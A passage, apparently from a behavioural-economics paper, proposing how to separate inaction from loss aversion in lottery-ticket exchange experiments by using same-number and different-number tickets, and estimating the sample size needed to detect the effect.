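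To allow for a moving reference point, the experimenter could run every row twice, once with tickets that have different numbers and once with tickets that have the same number. Two tickets with the same number always win or lose together, so nobody can lose by exchanging them, whatever the reference point is. Any effect of the default with these tickets must come from inaction, and any additional effect when the numbers differ comes from possible losses or the regret they would bring. A larger prize would also help, because under loss aversion the bonus must grow in proportion to the prize, while the trouble of speaking up stays the same. Each person should receive only one offer, so that practice does not weaken the effect of the default. Detecting a difference as large as Ert and Erev's 17 points with 80 percent probability would take about 130 people in each group, more than in any single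 group at St Andrews or New York University.
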